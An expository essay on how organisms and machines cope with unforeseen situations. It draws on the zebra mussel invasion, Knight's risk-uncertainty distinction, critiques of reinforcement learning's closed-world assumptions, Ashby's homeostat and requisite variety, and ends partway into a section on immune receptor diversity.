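# Robustness to unknown unknowns without explicit theory, and the limits of learning from experience

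## What the question means

Robustness to unknown unknowns is the ability to succeed, or at least to fail without disaster, in situations that nobody foresaw. Living things have some of this ability without any theory of what is coming. The zebra mussel, a small freshwater shellfish, spread through the American Great Lakes within a few years, although its ancestors had never lived there. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have asked where this ability comes from, what its limits are and whether machines could have it too.

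The zebra mussel is native to the Black, Caspian and Azov Seas. *Distribution and dispersal of the zebra mussel (Dreissena polymorpha)* (Griffiths, Schloesser and colleagues, 1991) dates its arrival in North America to late 1986, when an ocean-going ship probably discharged it with ballast water into Lake St. Clair, between Lake Huron and Lake Erie. Biologists first found it there in June 1988. After the 1990 breeding season, its range ran from the St. Clair River to the western end of Lake Ontario, with isolated populations in Lakes Huron, Michigan and Superior. At one Michigan power plant, mussel density reached 700,000 per square metre, according to the US Geological Survey's species profile, *Dreissena polymorpha*.

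Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) begin their argument about artificial intelligence in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* with the mussel. They write that the first mussels to arrive thrived in situations far outside anything evolution had exposed them to. They hold that evolution often produces such robustness by continually generating varied organisms and removing those that fail, and that machine learning largely overlooks the problem of coping with unforeseen situations.

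One famous success is not enough to tell how often introduced species succeed, or whether the Great Lakes were unfamiliar in any way that mattered to the mussel. The lakes were a new place, but much about them was ordinary. The mussel needs calcium for its shell, water below about 30°C and a steady supply of oxygen, and most of the lakes provide all three. It does badly where they don't. The USGS profile describes its distribution as severely limited in the central basin of Lake Erie, where the bottom water routinely runs short of oxygen. Boats and artificial waterways were not new to the species either. According to *Endangered Species*, canals had opened almost all the major drainages of Europe to it by the early nineteenth century. The invasion also tested other animals. The native clams of Lake St. Clair, which are as much products of evolution as the mussel is, had to cope with something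 new when mussels settled on their shells, and they have vanished from the lake.

### Risk, uncertainty and what nobody has thought of

A known unknown is a question that someone can state but cannot yet answer, such as whether it will rain on the day of the harvest. An unknown unknown is a situation that a given agent or designer has not conceived of and has therefore assigned no probability. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, made the phrase famous in 2002, but American weapons engineers had used it since the 1960s.

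Economics has an older, slightly different distinction. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight complained that people used the word "risk" both for quantities they can measure and for things they cannot. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other kind "uncertainty". He wanted to explain profit, which in his sense of the word comes from uncertainty rather than risk, because a firm that knows the odds can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as a regular cost.

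Knight also distinguished between ways of arriving at a probability. Anyone can calculate the chances for a fair die from its shape. An insurer cannot calculate the chance of a fire this way but can count how many similar buildings burned in the past. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because too few similar cases exist to count. He makes an estimate instead, and Knight held that it has no valid statistical basis.

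Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that nobody can express as a known or estimable probability. It is broader than unknown unknowns because it includes outcomes people have thought of, such as the manufacturer's failure, but cannot give a well-founded probability. The economist John Kay and the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King think that most of life is like this. Their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) describes a vast range of possibilities between the improbable events that statistics can handle and the events that no one can imagine. In an article also called *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay places the covid-19 pandemic in that range. Many people had expected a pandemic, but he sees no sense in asking how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. Lehman and colleagues treat Knightian uncertainty and unknown unknowns as roughly the same thing, but the difference matters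 in practice. A government can stockpile masks for a pandemic whose probability it cannot state, but it cannot do the same for a threat that no one has described.

Milton Friedman, a later Chicago economist, rejected Knight's distinction. "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event," he wrote in his textbook *Price Theory*. This view rests on an argument about betting that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey made between the wars. Suppose a man will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell him both, collect £1.20 and pay out £1 whatever the weather. A person can rule out such guaranteed losses only by choosing as though he held a consistent set of probabilities, and Friedman's school considered that consistency part of being rational.

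Kay answers that rational people decline most bets and say "I don't know". This works better for an investor than for an organism. A seed, for example, either germinates this spring or stays in the ground, and both options are bets.

The other reply, from Kay and King's book, concerns events that no one can yet describe. Before the wheel existed, nobody could discuss the chance of its invention, and afterwards there was nothing left to be uncertain about. Lehman and colleagues quote the passage where Kay and King write, "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." Kay (2016) had made a similar point about smartphones in *Radical uncertainty*. If someone had described one to Friedman in 1976, he would not have understood the description, let alone offered sensible odds.

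The wheel is a favourable case for this argument, since fully describing a simple invention nearly amounts to having it, whereas describing a new disease does not create it. But the main point also holds for other examples. Friedman's phrase was "every conceivable event", and a person's list of conceivable events leaves out whatever that person has not conceived. His defenders could add an entry called "something else" and give it a probability of, say, five percent, which would justify holding a general reserve. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, an aeroplane that carries more fuel than its route requires is better placed in many emergencies that no one listed. But no one could tell from the extra entry which response a particular emergency calls for.

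Knight's view was closer to Friedman's than Kay allows. The economists Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued in 1987 that readers had misunderstood Knight, and that he too thought people act as if they had subjective probabilities. Kay calls this a rewriting of history. But Knight insisted that the manufacturer does form a judgement of probability, and even estimates how likely that judgement is to be right. He added that the insurer's figures and the manufacturer's guess differ only in degree, though he denied that the guess rests on anything like the insurer's evidence.

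On this reading, Friedman can be right that a number is always available, even if that number is worthless. Lehman and colleagues point out that a neural network will likewise produce a probability for any input. There is no theoretical reason to expect that probability to be sensible when the input is far from everything in the network's training data.

### Unknown to whom?

Whether something is unknown depends on whose knowledge we mean. Knight illustrated this with an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that it contains both colours, so he has to bet as if the chances were even. Another knows that there are three red balls for every black one, so for him the chance of drawing red is 75 percent. We could add a third man who doesn't know the urn contains balls, and so has no opinion about the chance of drawing red.

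Similarly, a drought may be new to a plant that sprouted after the last dry year. But the plant's lineage may have survived hundreds of droughts, each of which killed the plants with the shallowest roots, and a meteorologist may have forecast this one months ahead. Lehman and colleagues mention cyanobacteria as a more extreme case. These microbes live for only hours, yet they keep track of the seasons across generations. No single cell lives through a change of season, but its lineage has been through an enormous number of them.

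Microbes and mussels do not conceive of anything, so under a literal definition every event would be an unknown unknown to them, even the return of spring. A more useful test for living things is precedent, meaning whether the conditions that shaped the lineage included anything that posed the same problem.

Whether a situation is unprecedented is still partly a matter of judgement. Knight observed that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so people can always find a class for an event if they define similarity loosely enough. Lake Erie was a new lake for the mussel, but fresh water with hard surfaces in it was quite familiar. Anyone who claims that an organism coped with the unprecedented therefore has to specify what was new about the situation and why that mattered for survival.

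### What is robust

Lehman and colleagues define robustness to Knightian uncertainty as an agent's capacity to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in novel and unforeseeable situations. They apply the idea to organisms, lineages and evolution as a whole. One of these can be robust where another is not.

An individual is robust if it gets through a surprise. A mouse's general fear of open spaces, for instance, can protect it from a kind of predator it has never encountered.

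A population or lineage is robust if enough of its members survive and reproduce, however many die. Zebra mussel populations are robust in this sense. A female can release up to a million eggs in a spawning season, and according to the USGS profile, 99 percent of larval deaths occur when the larvae settle, often on unsuitable surfaces. The typical larva can cope with very little, but the population persists because it produces so many larvae that enough survive.

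Finally, the whole process of life on Earth is robust as long as something goes on living and evolving. Lehman and colleagues consider it unlikely that even a full-scale nuclear war would extinguish evolution. They may well be right, but evolution could continue even if nearly every species alive today were lost. In a milder case, in the Great Lakes, the zebra mussel has since lost part of its original American range to a close relative, the quagga mussel, so invasive mussels persist there while one lineage replaces another.

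Evidence of robustness at one of these levels does not show robustness at the level below. A long-lived process may depend on lineages constantly failing, and a thriving population may depend on individuals constantly dying. A passenger in a self-driving car needs that car to cope, and the survival of the rest of the fleet doesn't help them.

### Theory, assumptions and gradients

According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution achieves robustness "without explicit theory, formalisms, or mathematical gradients". This does not mean that evolution depends on nothing.

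An explicit theory is a stated account of how something works, from which people can derive consequences and which they can criticise. A system can do without such a theory much more easily than it can do without assumptions. The mussel has no theory of lakes, but its way of life depends on certain conditions, including enough calcium in the water. North American mussels need about 25 milligrams per litre to keep their shells growing. In a loose sense, the mussel's body carries an unstated assumption that the mussel cannot revise. Reasoning also rests on assumptions. People judge the future by the past, as Knight noted, and so they rely on things continuing to behave as they have.

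A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number in a machine. Each slope is the rate at which the machine's error would rise if that number increased slightly. Training usually moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then measures the slopes again and repeats. In symbols, θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the adjustable numbers, L for the error, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step.

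A gradient shows how to improve on a given measure, but not why the improvement works. A network trained with gradients may contain no stated theory. Conversely, an engineer can work out from mechanics that a bridge will hold without computing the slope of any error. Mutation and selection use neither gradients nor theory, since variants arise and some leave more offspring than others.

Lehman and colleagues draw their main contrast with reinforcement learning, so following their argument requires a few of its terms. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it observes, either by picking one action or by giving each possible action a probability. A self-driving car's policy might take in camera images and output steering and braking commands.

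In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy to raise the expected total score. The designers don't have to demonstrate the right action, but they do have to choose the score and supply the situations in which the agent practises.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. A driving policy that learned only on American roads would face such a shift in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. A designer can foresee that change and train for it. An unknown unknown is a shift that the designer did not think of.

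The question about the mussel divides into three. The first is whether robustness to the unforeseen can arise without an explicit theory. One clear case would show that it can, provided that the situation was new in a respect that mattered. The second is who or what is robust. In the mussel's case it is the population, although most of the larvae die. The third is whether anyone can know beforehand that the robustness is there. A biologist could have judged the mussel's chances before any ship arrived by comparing its needs for calcium, oxygen and warmth with the water of Lake Erie. But that judgement would have relied on an explicit theory of what mussels require, the kind of theory that the mussel itself did without.

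## The argument from evolution

The zebra mussel is one illustration in the longer argument of Lehman and colleagues, which comes down to six claims:

1. An open world keeps producing situations that nobody can list beforehand.
2. Evolution uses no stated theory, no probabilities and no gradients.
3. The organisms it produces often cope with such situations anyway.
4. They cope because evolution keeps many different strategies alive and lets later events remove the bad ones.
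5. Explicit theory is therefore not required for this kind of robustness.
6. Methods built on a closed formal problem, one that fixes in advance what can happen, tend to miss it.

The first two claims are the least controversial. Other people and other organisms make up much of the world, and they keep inventing things. Blind mutation and selection use no theory, gradients or probability calculations. Claim 3 depends on the biological record, and the rest depend on how evolution is supposed to produce the result.

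### Diversify-and-filter

Lehman and colleagues call the process in claim 4 "diversify-and-filter". They contrast it with "anticipate-and-train", the usual way to make a machine robust. Engineers collect as many relevant situations as they can foresee, train one system on them and deploy it. When it fails in use, they add the failures to the collection and train again. Diversify-and-filter does not require foresight. It relies on four mechanisms that work together.

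One part of the argument is persistence. A lineage continues only if it survives whatever happens, however long it has already lasted. Organisms well adapted to present conditions may outbreed their rivals for a thousand generations and still die out when conditions change. The trilobites, an early group of marine arthropods, prospered for over 200 million years before they declined and went extinct. Lehman and colleagues attribute the decline to predators such as early jawed fish.

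This filter is limited because it works only after the fact. Selection favours whatever reproduces best now, so a trait that prepares a population for a rare catastrophe but reduces reproduction in the meantime can disappear long before the catastrophe arrives. Prepared lineages can benefit from their preparation only if some of them still exist at that point.

That is why the variety of strategies matters. Lehman and colleagues describe each organism as a bet on how to go on living, and they note that evolution tends to spread its bets, since organisms that find a new food or a new place to live escape their competitors. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, analyse a simple model that shows what spreading achieves. Each individual takes one of two actions, A or B. The environment, which is the same for everyone, then determines which action succeeds. Individuals that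 took the successful action leave m offspring and the others leave none. If A succeeds with probability p, and a fraction f of the lineage takes A, the lineage's expected growth rate (in logarithms) is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f equals p.

Suppose that m is 2 and A succeeds nine times in ten. If every member of the lineage takes A, the lineage averages 1.8 offspring per individual per generation. If a tenth take B instead, the average falls to 1.64, and in nine generations out of ten those members seem wasted. But the first bad generation kills the whole uniform lineage, so its chance of lasting fifty generations is about 0.5 percent. The divided lineage survives every bad generation and grows by about 45 percent per generation over the long run.

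This model specifies both possible states of the environment and gives them fixed probabilities, so it describes risk rather than Knightian uncertainty. It explains why variety protects a lineage from a shock that all its members face. If the shock is entirely new, variety protects the lineage only if some variant happens to be suited to it.

Organisms also create novelty for one another. Prey face an unforeseen situation when a predator hunts in a new way, as does the predator when its prey develop a new defence. Evolution therefore produces both the strategies and the situations that test them, so lineages keep meeting surprises even when the climate and landscape stay the same.

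The last mechanism is a search space in which anything can change, including how organisms learn. Engineers usually choose a learning procedure and keep it, whereas evolution has revised nervous systems, memory and the growth of the body. In mammals, for example, it has produced fear responses that rely on simple visual features and use less neural processing than careful recognition would. These responses raise many false alarms, but a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. Evolution can even alter which variations are likely to arise. Some people are born with six working fingers on each hand, because a mutation can reuse the developmental program that builds a whole finger. A lineage with modular programs like this can produce new bodies more easily, and selection can favour that capacity.

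Lehman and colleagues present the four mechanisms as a hypothesis. They support it with examples but report no experiment that removes one mechanism to test whether the robustness disappears.

### Genomes as hypotheses

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to tests that could prove it false. Lehman and colleagues apply this idea to evolution, comparing a genome to a hypothesis about how an organism can persist. The hypothesis is refuted if the organism leaves no lasting line of descendants. Survival never confirms it for good, because future conditions may still refute it. Science and evolution both pursue many rival hypotheses at once, and both develop new ones from those that succeed. For example, biologists have greatly expanded Darwin's theory, much as mutation produces new variants of an existing genome.

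Evolution and science both eliminate errors, but the comparison leaves out what a theory adds. When a prediction fails, a scientist can check the reasoning for the faulty assumption. An organism's death doesn't show which gene was at fault, or whether any was, since selection also removes bets that were merely unlucky, as Lehman and colleagues acknowledge. A scientist can also derive a consequence that nobody has observed and test it on purpose, at a time and scale where failure does little harm. A genome faces only the tests that happen to arise, and the organism dies if it fails them. Science is therefore a poor example to support the claim that robustness needs no explicit theory, because it owes much of its speed to theories that people can state and criticise.

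### What an existence proof establishes

Lehman and colleagues reason that if evolution has produced such robust organisms without any formalism, then formalisms are "not logically requisite". One case is enough to establish this. If mussels cope with the unforeseen, and no theory went into making them, then theory was unnecessary, whatever explains their success. The inference therefore does not need claim 4, though diversify-and-filter matters to people who want to reproduce the result in a machine.

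One of the examples that Lehman and colleagues use is an American who rents a car in Britain and manages to drive on the left. Evolution had no theory of traffic, but the driver knows that British cars keep left and can work out what this means at a roundabout. Her success shows that a process without a theory can produce creatures that use theories. It doesn't show that theory is unnecessary. The mussel is better evidence for that, although its body may still encode a good deal about its surroundings that nobody has stated.

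Even a perfect existence proof shows only that something is possible, not that anyone has the resources or time to do it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made this point about the related argument that engineers will soon create machine intelligence because evolution created human intelligence. As quoted in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), they say the argument also needs the premise that we will soon have enough computing power to repeat the relevant evolutionary processes. An engineer who hopes to evolve robustness needs a similar premise, and Lehman and colleagues do not estimate the computing power required.

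A single success is also weak evidence of how long the process normally takes. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) raises the possibility that human-like intelligence evolved much sooner than one should expect through good luck, or took too long through bad luck. This doubt applies less to the mussel's kind of robustness because, if claim 3 is right, many separate lineages have it.

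Lo and Zhao give the question of speed a mathematical form. In their model, the odds in the environment change permanently, and a small share q of the population already behaves in the way that suits the new odds. Selection alone then has to spread that behaviour. When q is very small, the expected number of generations before the population has made up a given part of its lost growth is roughly

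log(1/q) / Δ,

where Δ is the growth advantage of the better-suited lineage in each generation. If the chance that A succeeds moves from 0.5 to 0.6, Δ is only about 0.02. Making the suitable behaviour a thousand times rarer at the start then adds about 340 generations. That is two weeks for a microbe that divides every hour and more than three centuries for an animal that breeds once a year. After a drastic change, from 0.9 to 0.5, the same rarity costs only about 14 generations, because selection is so much stronger.

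Because of the logarithm, selection works fairly well even when the suitable behaviour is rare, but on its own it can't produce a behaviour that no individual has. Nobody can guarantee that some individual already has the behaviour suited to an unforeseen event. Mutation could introduce it, as Lo and Zhao note, but they leave mutation out, so their results don't show how long that would take.

Learning removes this obstacle in the model. If individuals improve their behaviour and pass the improvement on, the population adapts within a bounded expected time even if nobody starts with the right behaviour. However, Lo and Zhao assume that learning always closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the new optimum, so learners move in the right direction from the start. In a truly new situation, that direction may be the hardest thing to know. Lo and Zhao also examine agents that generate variants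 of themselves and judge them against a mistaken target. More search then brings these agents to the wrong behaviour faster. Selection can eventually correct the population because it acts on actual outcomes, not on anyone's measure of success. This supports Lehman and colleagues' faith in reality as a filter, but the correction may be slow enough that people would rather not wait for it.

### What reinforcement learning leaves out

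Claim 6 is about formal problems, and Lehman and colleagues concentrate on the Markov decision process, which underlies reinforcement learning. In this process, an agent in a fixed environment repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Researchers have devised many variations, but Lehman and colleagues object that nearly all of them require somebody to quantify a future whose important features are unknown.

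Their first complaint is that the standard problem assumes the agent will work in the same fixed environment in which it trained. Engineers know this is false and often vary the training conditions at random to compensate, but they have to decide what to vary. For example, a robot that has practised on a thousand kinds of floor is ready for a new floor, but it may not be ready for a dog if its training never included one.

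Discounting limits how far ahead the agent's training takes account of consequences. The usual objective is to maximise the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With γ at 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its size. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that is a loss less than two minutes away. Engineers can raise γ to 0.999, and the same loss then counts for 37 percent, but a loss 10,000 steps away is again negligible. Higher values also make learning slower and noisier. Some methods maximise the average reward and avoid discounting altogether. According to Lehman and colleagues, these often assume instead that the agent can recover from any mistake, which rules out the disasters that matter most.

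Most training also consists of separate episodes. A walking robot starts at one point, reaches a goal and starts again as if it were new, although its motors wear out over time. A robot that gains a second on each trip by straining its motors will look better in every episode but break down sooner. Evolution has no such breaks between generations. A beaver's dam outlasts the beaver, and offspring begin life with whatever energy and surroundings their parents left them.

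The objection to expected reward is that an average hides how much outcomes vary. Lehman and colleagues compare two taxis that both take 40 minutes on average, one give or take 5 minutes and the other give or take 20. The difference matters to a passenger with a plane to catch, but an agent that maximises average reward may treat the two taxis as equal. The danger grows when many copies of one policy are in use. If hundreds of self-driving cars with the same weakness meet the same rare weather, they all fail on the same day. The uniform lineage in Lo and Zhao's model died out in a similar way, despite having the highest average.

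An animal dies if its temperature, water or acidity goes outside certain limits. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that no single reward, maximised on average, can represent a goal such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. The best policy under such a budget may be to forage half of the time, chosen at random, because always foraging is too dangerous and never foraging brings in no food. For any single reward, however, some policy without randomness achieves the maximum. Yet the budget is easy to write down, and researchers already study decision problems with such constraints, so the argument counts against the standard objective more than against formal methods in general.

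Lehman and colleagues use mushrooms to show why a neural network's ability to generalise doesn't solve the problem. An agent learns to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps, and eats any that fall on the edible side of the boundary it has learned. If it finds an unfamiliar species whose measurements lie between those of the known kinds, the network still places it on one side or the other. A sensible forager would leave the mushroom alone, even if it combined features of several edible species, because it is new and a mistake could be fatal.

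The example is persuasive about the network, but the forager has two advantages. She already knows that mushrooms can kill, so the kind of danger is familiar even though the species is not. She also loses little by not eating it. A car that meets something strange at motorway speed has no equally safe option, since braking may be as dangerous as carrying on. Lehman and colleagues recognise that detecting a new situation does not settle what to do about it.

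Two later works suggest that these omissions are less inherent to formal methods than Lehman and colleagues expected. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that represents Knightian uncertainty directly. In one test it chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The agent maximises its worst-case payoff, so it chooses the second machine and stays with it even if the first pays better for a while. It does not need a probability for what the mechanism will do. But its designers gave it the two machines and the two ranges, so the test includes nothing they had not conceived of.

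*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) comes closer to the real difficulty. Its agent starts out unaware of some states of its environment. When it encounters one, it adds the state to its list and gives it a deliberately uninformative initial value, which it can revise with further experience. The paper bounds the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, and the bound is competitive with those for methods that face no unknown states. Lehman and colleagues thought unknown unknowns might be very hard to capture mathematically, and this paper offers a formal treatment of them. However, its agent practises over repeated episodes, and because the bound applies to total losses, the agent could still do badly when it first meets a new state.

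A trained system may also be more robust than its formal training objective requires. Lehman and colleagues concede that large language models are useful in many open-world situations, although their training assumes a closed world. They attribute this to the enormous breadth of the training data and the networks' surprising ability to generalise from it. Settling Claim 6 therefore requires evidence of how trained systems behave, not just inspection of the equations.

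### Attempts to build it

Lehman and colleagues do not recommend simply switching to evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, because they think most of these algorithms lack the four mechanisms. Most search for the best answer to a fixed problem, and all the candidates compete with one another, so the population soon becomes nearly uniform. Artificial life, which builds simulated worlds where digital creatures compete for resources, is closer to natural evolution. But nobody had worked out how to keep such a world innovating for long. As far as Lehman and colleagues knew, nobody had tested whether one produces robustness to the unforeseen either, so their paper's central positive proposal was untried in machines.

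They want open-ended search, a process that keeps producing new things without a final goal. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define it by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. A system is open-ended if it is both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing everything up to item t. The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later item T′ with a higher expected error. It is learnable if seeing more of the history always lowers the expected error for a given future item. Television static is not open-ended, because an observer who has learned that it is random noise has nothing further to discover.

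By this standard, Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended. The program improved by playing Go against itself and kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from, but it never had to deal with anything except Go. They also discuss AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month because the richness of the tasks and the size of its network were limited. So a system can be open-ended to an observer without facing the kind of surprise that concerns Lehman and colleagues, and it may run out of novelty even within its own world.

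Their paper seems to have few published replies. Hamidi and Deacon build on it. They describe adaptation as having two engines, one that optimises for a known goal and another that generates variety without a goal, and they say the second handles unknown unknowns. They offer an argument for this but no new test. They add that evolution cannot explain everything about agents, because it can only begin once something copies itself with variations. A programmer who uses diversify-and-filter has to supply that starting point.

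*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment. It uses Core War, a 1980s game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, these specialists could beat or tie with 96.3 percent of the human-written programs, but on average each one did so against only 27.9 percent. Kumar and colleagues then evolved programs in rounds, each new one against the winners of earlier rounds. Over the rounds, the programs did better on average against human-written opponents that had played no part in their evolution.

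This is some evidence that adversaries that keep changing can produce robustness to opponents not seen in training. Variety within the search also helped, since results got worse when Kumar and colleagues removed the part of the method that preserves it. But the rules of Core War never changed, and the learning mechanism could not evolve. The mutations were not blind either, because they were proposed by a language model that had been given a short manual for the game's programming language. Over the rounds, programs from independent runs became more alike in behaviour, though not in their code. Within a fixed game, that may simply mean they were finding a good general strategy, but they might also have shared a weakness if the rules had changed.

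Lehman and colleagues suggest a more direct trial for reinforcement learning. Researchers would train many different policies that all solve the ordinary version of a task, then eliminate those that fail on a series of unusual cases. People or a language model would come up with these cases, so the filter would include only surprises they could foresee. Nobody has to think of the tests in natural selection, but those tests are real events in which organisms die.

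## How trial and error finds a response nobody planned

Natural selection is trial and error across generations, and most of the variants die. Other systems use trial and error within one lifetime. They need a source of variation, a test, and a way to keep what passes. Someone who tries the keys on a ring one by one has all three, because the keys differ, the lock tests each one, and she stops when the door opens. She doesn't have to understand locks, but the right key has to be on the ring and trying the wrong ones must do no harm.

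### A machine that rewires itself

In the late 1940s, the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby built an electrical machine, the homeostat, to show how a mechanism with no plan could come to behave suitably. He started from the fact that an animal stays alive only while certain quantities, such as its temperature and blood sugar, remain within limits. He called these quantities essential variables, and considered an animal adapted to its surroundings when its behaviour keeps them within their limits.

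The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The magnet's angle represents an essential variable, and its limit lies about 45 degrees from the centre. Each unit sends the other three a current that grows as its magnet turns, so every magnet pushes on all the others. The electrical connections determine the strength and direction of these pushes. After a small nudge, the magnets return to the centre under some settings but swing further out under others until they reach their limits.

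When a magnet passes its limit, a relay closes and a rotary switch moves that unit to a new setting. The four switches have 25 positions each, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so they don't favour a good answer. If the new setting fails too, the switch moves again two or three seconds later. If the magnets settle, the relay stays open and the switch stays where it is, so the machine keeps the good setting.

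In one test, Ashby let a single unit act on itself and then reversed its connection, so the current that had pulled the magnet back now pushed it away. The first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back.

In another test, Ashby joined two of the homeostat's magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable, its switches moved, and it found a setting that held. When Ashby lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, which showed that the new setting depended on the fibre. Ashby had not thought of this complication when he built the machine, but he had designed it to respond to the effect, a magnet moving beyond its limit.

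Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary automatic pilot, which levels an aeroplane by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on its wings. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot keeps making every roll worse. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the roll passed a limit. It would then try other connections until one levelled the plane, provided the plane was high enough to survive the failed attempts.

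Ashby later concluded, much more broadly, that every isolated system governed by fixed laws moves towards some equilibrium. One objection, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, is that some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states without settling. The homeostat settles whether or not the broader claim is true, because Ashby gave it a switch that moves only when something is wrong, and some of the switch's settings work.

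### Why partial success matters

Blind search works for a machine with four units, but it can become hopeless in a larger one. In an example adapted from Ashby, a system has 1,000 parts, and each part has a one-half chance of finding a suitable setting at each trial. The search time depends on which suitable settings the system can keep from one trial to the next.

Suppose that all the parts have to be right at once, and that the system discards every setting when any part is wrong. Each trial then succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the search takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials on average, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries at one trial per second.

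Now suppose the parts adapt one after another, and each keeps its setting once it is right. Each part needs two trials on average, so the whole system needs about 2,000 trials, or 33 minutes.

If the parts all search at the same time and each keeps its own success, about half are right after the first trial and half of the rest after the second. After ten trials, about one part is still wrong. The chance that every part is right after t trials is

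(1 − 2⁻ᵗ)¹⁰⁰⁰,

and the average time to finish works out at about 11 trials.

None of the parts has foresight in any of these searches. The first is slow because a system with 999 correct parts gets the same response as a system with none, and then loses all 999. A four-dial combination lock likewise opens only when every dial is correct, so a thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicked at the right digit, he would need at most 40 attempts. Blind search is feasible on a large scale only where the system can detect and keep partial success.

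Every magnet in the homeostat pushes on every other, so a setting that suits one unit can stop working when another unit changes. Ashby concluded that a much larger homeostat built the same way would have practically no chance of settling.

Whether success comes in parts also depends on the surroundings. Ashby (1960), in *Adaptation in Iterated and Serial Systems*, argued that most everyday environments are favourable because most things in them stay put and affect only a few others. The ground doesn't move, and dipping a pen in an inkwell changes hardly anything else in the room. An animal can therefore solve one problem without upsetting its solution to another. Ashby cites an experiment in which a sea anemone received pieces of meat alternating with filter paper soaked in meat juice, always on the same side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials it rejected the paper. When the experimenter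 moved to the other side of the mouth, the anemone accepted the paper again and had to learn separately to reject it there.

Some problems have parts that an animal can master only in a certain order. In another experiment that Ashby describes, chimpanzees could open boxes to get tokens, which they could exchange for fruit. They learned to open the boxes only if they had already learned what the tokens were worth. If they faced the whole problem at once, they never got the fruit.

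Ashby based his picture of the everyday environment on common observation rather than measurement, and he did not think it held everywhere. If the normal activity of one part keeps disturbing another, the second part may take an enormous time to adapt. He expected both animals and machines to fail in surroundings that were too complex and too closely connected.

### How many responses are enough

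Even an efficient search can find only responses the system can make. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby worked out the minimum number of responses a system needs and called this result the law of requisite variety.

Suppose a room should stay at a fixed temperature. The weather can cool it to between 0 and 5 degrees below that target, and the heater can add 0, 2 or 4 degrees. The table shows how far the room's temperature ends up from the target.

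| Weather lowers the room by | Heater adds 0 | Heater adds 2 | Heater adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 | −1 |

With the best setting in each row, the room is either on target or one degree below it. No choice of settings can leave fewer than two different results. No number appears twice in a column, so each heater setting produces a given result in at most one kind of weather. The three settings can therefore produce the same result in at most three of the six kinds of weather. The general rule, which Ashby put as "only variety can destroy variety", is that if there are r disturbances and c responses, and no response gives the same result for two disturbances, at least r/c different results remain.

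The law comes from counting, so no invention can get around it. But it assumes that each response gives a different result for every disturbance, and often one response can deal with many. A mussel that closes its shell gets some protection from a fish, a crab and a burst of dirty water. Ashby allowed for this by lowering the minimum to r/(ck) when each response gives the same result for up to k disturbances. General-purpose responses are therefore especially useful against events that nobody has listed.

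A system with enough responses may still use the wrong one. The heater needs information about the weather, which a thermometer can supply. The homeostat has no instrument that identifies what has gone wrong, so it tries settings and rejects those that fail. For unknown unknowns, nobody can fill in the rows of the table, so the law gives a designer a reason to add variety but no way to determine how much is enough.

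### Antibodies to artificial chemicals

The immune system makes a huge variety of receptors before any particular infection arrives. Receptors are molecules on the surface of white blood cells called B cells and T cells, and they stick to other molecules with a matching shape. B cells can also release their receptors into the blood as antibodies. A human has only about 20,000 genes, far too few for every receptor to have its own, so each developing cell joins together a random selection of gene segments, with further random changes where the segments meet. This produces many millions of different receptors, most of which will never be useful.

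Some of these receptors bind to the body's own molecules and could do serious damage. The body therefore tests the cells as they mature, and kills or disables many of the cells that bind strongly to its own tissue before they can do harm.

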